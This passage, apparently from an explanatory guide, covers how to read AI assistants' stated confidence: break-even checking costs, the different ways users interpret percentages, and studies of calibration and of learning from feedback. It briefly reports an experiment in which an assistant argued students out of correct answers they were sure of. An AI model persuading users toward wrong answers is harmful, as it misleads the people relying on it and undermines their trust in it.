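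When teams followed the confidence scores, they got the right answer only 52.3% of the time. They cited the scores as a reason in 2.2% of their decisions, so the 52.3% figure probably rests on few cases. The systems may also have used the scale differently, in which case a separate log for each would make their numbers comparable. Agreement between the two systems seemed a much better guide, with a reported accuracy of 100%, but that rate can't hold in general because Gor and colleagues also describe cases in which both systems agreed on a wrong answer.

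### When the correction changes a decision

A corrected hit rate is useful only if it changes what the user does. Suppose an undetected error costs $100 and a check costs $25. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, trusting it has an expected cost of 0.2 × $100 = $20, so checking isn't worthwhile. If the chance is actually 65%, the expected cost of trusting it rises to $35, so the user should check. Checking is worthwhile when the chance is below 75%.

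In this example, a user who takes 80% at face value when the true rate is 65% loses 10 per claim, or 1,000 over 100 claims, which is the price of 40 checks. As with the two users in the section on measures, the harm depends on the costs: the difference between 80% and 65% matters here only when a check costs between 20 and 35.

This assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only 80% of them, it prevents an expected loss of 80 × (1 − hit rate), which exceeds 25 only when the hit rate is below about 69%. The user should therefore accept more claims without checking.

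If checks are perfect, a user who starts from the published 70% should check every 80% claim, since trusting one means an average loss of 30. Keeping a log therefore requires no extra checks at first. If five of the first ten claims are correct, the estimate falls to 63% and the user should keep checking. If nine are correct, the estimate rises to 77%, the expected loss from trusting a claim falls to about 23, and the user can stop checking.

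A user who stops checking and trusts every claim sees few new outcomes and may never learn that the estimate was too high. With a weight of 20, nine hits in ten still leave a 39% chance that the true hit rate is below the break-even point of 75%. The user can guard against an overestimate by continuing to check a random tenth of the claims. Each check costs 25 but saves about 23 on average by catching errors, so its net cost is less than 2.

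### What people take "confident" to mean

These calculations treat the number as the probability that a claim is true, but many people read it differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who regularly used AI chatbots. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

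Each reading leads to different behaviour. Someone who thinks 80% of a medical answer is accurate may try to find the inaccurate part, while someone who thinks the system has checked the answer may not check it themselves. Eight interviews can show that these readings exist but not how common they are.

In a separate experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some screenshots showed source icons, some showed high or low confidence through a percentage (such as 85% or 30%), a label or a phrase in the answer, and some showed neither. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a very small difference given how much the stated confidence varied.

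Trust had varied slightly with the type of indicator, but those differences disappeared once the researchers told people whether the answer was right. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of how likely it was to be right, so this result doesn't show that stated confidence is useless. The confidence is still relevant to whether they should trust the chatbot's next answer, but one outcome provides little evidence about that.

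Trust fell further, on average, after high confidence than after low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. The Brier score, which is a proper score, also penalises confident errors more, with a penalty for a wrong answer of 0.72 at 85% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. But part of the larger fall in trust may reflect a higher starting point, because people had rated the confident answers more favourably before they learned the truth.

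Words of doubt can be more useful than these small effects suggest, if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI's replies to instructions for placing puzzle pieces. They rated correct and incorrect replies as equally likely to be correct when the replies were generic, but rated the correct ones 28 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 when the replies were hedged. When the model added its own hedges, the difference was only 9 points, smaller than the 17 points for replies that described the piece.

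### Does better calibration change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when a model's probabilities are better calibrated. The models were ordinary classifiers, not chatbots. In one task, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the probability that a borrower would repay. Each person judged 20 cases and learned each outcome.

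Statistical correction lowered the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people reported about the same trust in the corrected and uncorrected models, and followed their probabilities about equally closely when making decisions.

A different correction did affect people's decisions. It comes from prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, a system can show 90% when it means 80%. When the researchers adjusted the calibrated probabilities this way, people's decisions correlated more strongly with them in both tasks.

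The result is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the probabilities and people's decisions, and a correlation can stay the same when every decision shifts by the same amount. If a model lowers all its figures by 15 percentage points, so that "80%" becomes "65%", everyone might become more cautious without changing the correlation. In the checking example, that shift is what saves money. Each method also had only 30 or 35 people per task, so the tests could have missed a modest effect.

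The prospect-theory correction deliberately makes the displayed numbers too extreme, so it will mislead a user who reads them literally or calculates with them. A user who keeps a log would see this and could then read "90%" as 80%.

### Can people learn to correct the number?

People can learn from experience that an AI is overconfident, at least under ideal conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 answers from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each time, participants briefly saw moving dots of different colours, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

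Each person saw one of four versions of the AI:

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to accept an answer only if its confidence was above about 75%. People accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, while still accepting 92% of the right ones.

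In the group with reversed confidence, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they got more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. With so few trials, someone whose true accuracy was 70% would fail this test about 23% of the time, so some of the 44% had probably learned something. Reversed confidence is also unusual in assistants, though Lee found a weak version of it in GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 in a test with three handwritten texts.

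The experiment was much easier than everyday use. From the confidence alone, an ideal observer could have judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time (an ROC area above 0.99). In the tests described above, real models' numerical confidence had areas of only 0.51 to 0.68. With such a weak signal, even a perfect learner would often be wrong, and people would learn much less from 50 outcomes. Participants also saw only one kind of question and never had to wait for an outcome.

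Feedback may be the most important difference. In a series of experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that tried to persuade them of an answer. In one, the assistant argued either for the right answer in all four opening conversations or for the wrong one in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The table shows how often it succeeded:

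| Assistant's earlier record | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 67% | 38% |
| Four wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers trusted the unreliable assistant much less. Students who didn't learn them showed no sign of knowing which kind of assistant they had, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The experiment concerned the assistant's accuracy, not its stated confidence, but a user also needs to know outcomes to learn what "80%" means.

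The 67% also shows the risk of reading too much into a short run of successes. By the update at the start of this section, four correct answers in a row would raise a 70% estimate only to 75%. After a record of that length, most of the students with a reliable assistant gave up a correct answer they had been sure of.

Jones and colleagues point out that everyday feedback is often late, unclear or missing. People usually ask about things they don't already know, so they may not notice an error. Career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and even then the result could have other causes. A log can preserve what the assistant said until the outcome is known. For questions whose answers can be checked quickly, a few random checks can provide the missing feedback.

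Regular feedback also helped the trivia teams, who learned over several rounds which AI systems to trust. When their two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later.

### Questions to ask about a stated confidence

- What exactly is supposed to be 80% likely? It could be one claim, the whole answer or the success of a task.
- How often have this assistant's 80% claims about this kind of question been true, and how many of them did someone check?
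- Are its 90% claims true more often than its 60% ones? If not, what is the base rate for this kind of question?
- Do the published results come from the same model, with similar questions and the same wording of the request? If not, how many outcomes are they really worth?
- At what hit rate would checking stop being worthwhile, and does the corrected estimate fall on the other side of it from 80%?
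- If the claim is false, when and how will the error come to light?
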